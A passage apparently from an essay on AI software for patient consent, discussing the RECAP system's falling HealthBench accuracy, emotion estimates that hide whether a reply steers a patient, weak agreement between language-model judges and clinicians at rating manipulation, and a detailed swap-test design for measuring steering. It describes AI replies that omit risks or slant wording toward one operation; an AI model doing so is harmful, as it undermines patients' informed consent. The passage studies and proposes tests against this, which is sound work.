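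The results on HealthBench, a test that scores health conversations against criteria written by physicians, are more worrying. RECAP raised the largest model's overall score from 0.46 to 0.54, but its accuracy score fell from 0.17 to 0.14. Accuracy also fell by 0.02 in each of the two smaller models. Each fall is close to the margin of error, but all three models lost accuracy. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that replies can lose accuracy by leaving out key information, and they regard this as a choice for whoever deploys the system rather than a defect. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that comforts people between appointments, but it would be a defect in consent software, because leaving out a risk can change the patient's decision.

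The estimates RECAP shows the clinician also don't reveal whether a reply steers the patient. "Fear: 5" may be accurate even if the reply goes on to describe lumpectomy as the gentle way out, so a clinician can approve the estimate without learning how the reply treats the two operations. The patient may not see the estimate at all. A hospital would also have to restrict the use of these estimates, because someone who wanted to exploit a patient could use a record that she feels guilty and powerless.

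Designers could fix part of this by letting the emotional profile influence only the opening of the reply. The software would tailor how it acknowledges the patient's fear, then insert the same approved comparison of the operations that every patient gets, frightened or calm. This fits the limited experimental evidence that supporting the patient affects choices less than softening the description of one option.

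A hospital that plans to have a second model check for manipulation should compare its judgments with those of human judges before relying on it. When five language models rated the same replies as the oncology fellows, their scores correlated only weakly with the fellows' scores (between 0.09 and 0.26) and were too high by 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 5. Spotting manipulation is a different task, and newer models may do better at it.

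### A swap test for steering

None of these rules or designs can show by itself that a system's tone leaves choices alone. For that, someone has to vary the tone and count what people choose. The simplest version is a swap test with two messages about the same decision. Both contain the same facts in the same order, but the warm wording goes with lumpectomy in one and mastectomy in the other. Swapping "happily" and "sadly" in the original message about breast surgery gives this version:

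> Survival is the same with both operations. **Sadly**, lumpectomy keeps most of the breast, and several weeks of radiation follow. **Happily**, mastectomy removes the whole breast, and recovery from surgery takes longer.

The result sounds bizarre, which is itself a warning. "Happily" fits naturally beside keeping a breast and not beside losing one, so readers might react to the strangeness instead of the warmth. A better pair would attach the feeling to something that it suits, such as relief at keeping the breast in one message and relief at avoiding radiation in the other:

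> Survival is the same with both operations. Lumpectomy keeps most of the breast, **which can be a great relief**, and several weeks of radiation usually follow. Mastectomy removes the whole breast, and most women with a cancer like this one avoid radiation.

> Survival is the same with both operations. Lumpectomy keeps most of the breast, and several weeks of radiation usually follow. Mastectomy removes the whole breast, and most women with a cancer like this one avoid radiation, **which can be a great relief**.

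Before recruiting anyone, the testers should ask clinicians who don't know the purpose of the test to list the medical facts in each message. If the lists differ, the test will measure the effect of content as well as tone. Each volunteer then reads one randomly assigned message, imagines having the diagnosis and chooses an operation. The steering effect is the share of volunteers who choose lumpectomy after reading about relief at keeping the breast, minus the share who choose it after reading about relief at avoiding radiation.

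The number of volunteers depends on how small an effect the testers want to detect. Suppose half would choose lumpectomy after one message and 55% after the other. By the usual conventions, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. These conventions give the constants 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

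$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.25 + 0.2475)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

So the test needs about 1,560 people per group, or 3,120 in total. If 780 people in one group and 858 in the other chose lumpectomy, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 8.5.

Most of the experiments on medical wording and AI messages were much smaller. For each one, the next table shows the smallest shift from 50% that groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting. The studies had different outcomes and starting points, so the table compares only their sizes.

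| Study | People per group | Smallest shift it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues, knee scan messages | about 65 | 23 points |
| Barnato and Arnold, intensive-care videos | about 128 | 17 points |
| Chuan, clinical trial answers | 220 | 13 points |
| Akbulut and colleagues, supplements | about 1,060 | 6 points |
| Swap test | 1,560 | 5 points |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a 2.5-point shift would take about 6,270 people per group. This matters because the swap test compares two messages that push people in opposite directions. If both push equally hard, a 5-point effect means that each message moves only 2.5% of people compared with an even-handed one.

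Even an effect of 5 percentage points would change 5,000 decisions for every 100,000 patients who read the message. Recruiting 3,120 people for the test would cost $1,560 at the 50 cents that Ahmad and colleagues paid each participant, although the signs of careless answers in that study suggest paying more to get better ones.

Testers should also ask volunteers about their priorities before showing them the message, because groups with different priorities could react in opposite ways that cancel out in the overall share. Each subgroup would need about as many people as the whole test to detect a shift of the same size, so a hospital should choose one or two important subgroups in advance.

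A study that compares two messages tests only those two. To test a chatbot, researchers could give each volunteer a different reply from a large sample, after checking the facts in every reply. They should start with imaginary patients, because deliberately slanting messages to real ones would be hard to justify. The AI Act's research exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

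A hospital needs more people in a study to show that its software is safe than to find a fault. With 1,560 people per group and no true effect, the whole confidence interval has only about a 60% chance of falling within 5 points of zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,100 people per group.
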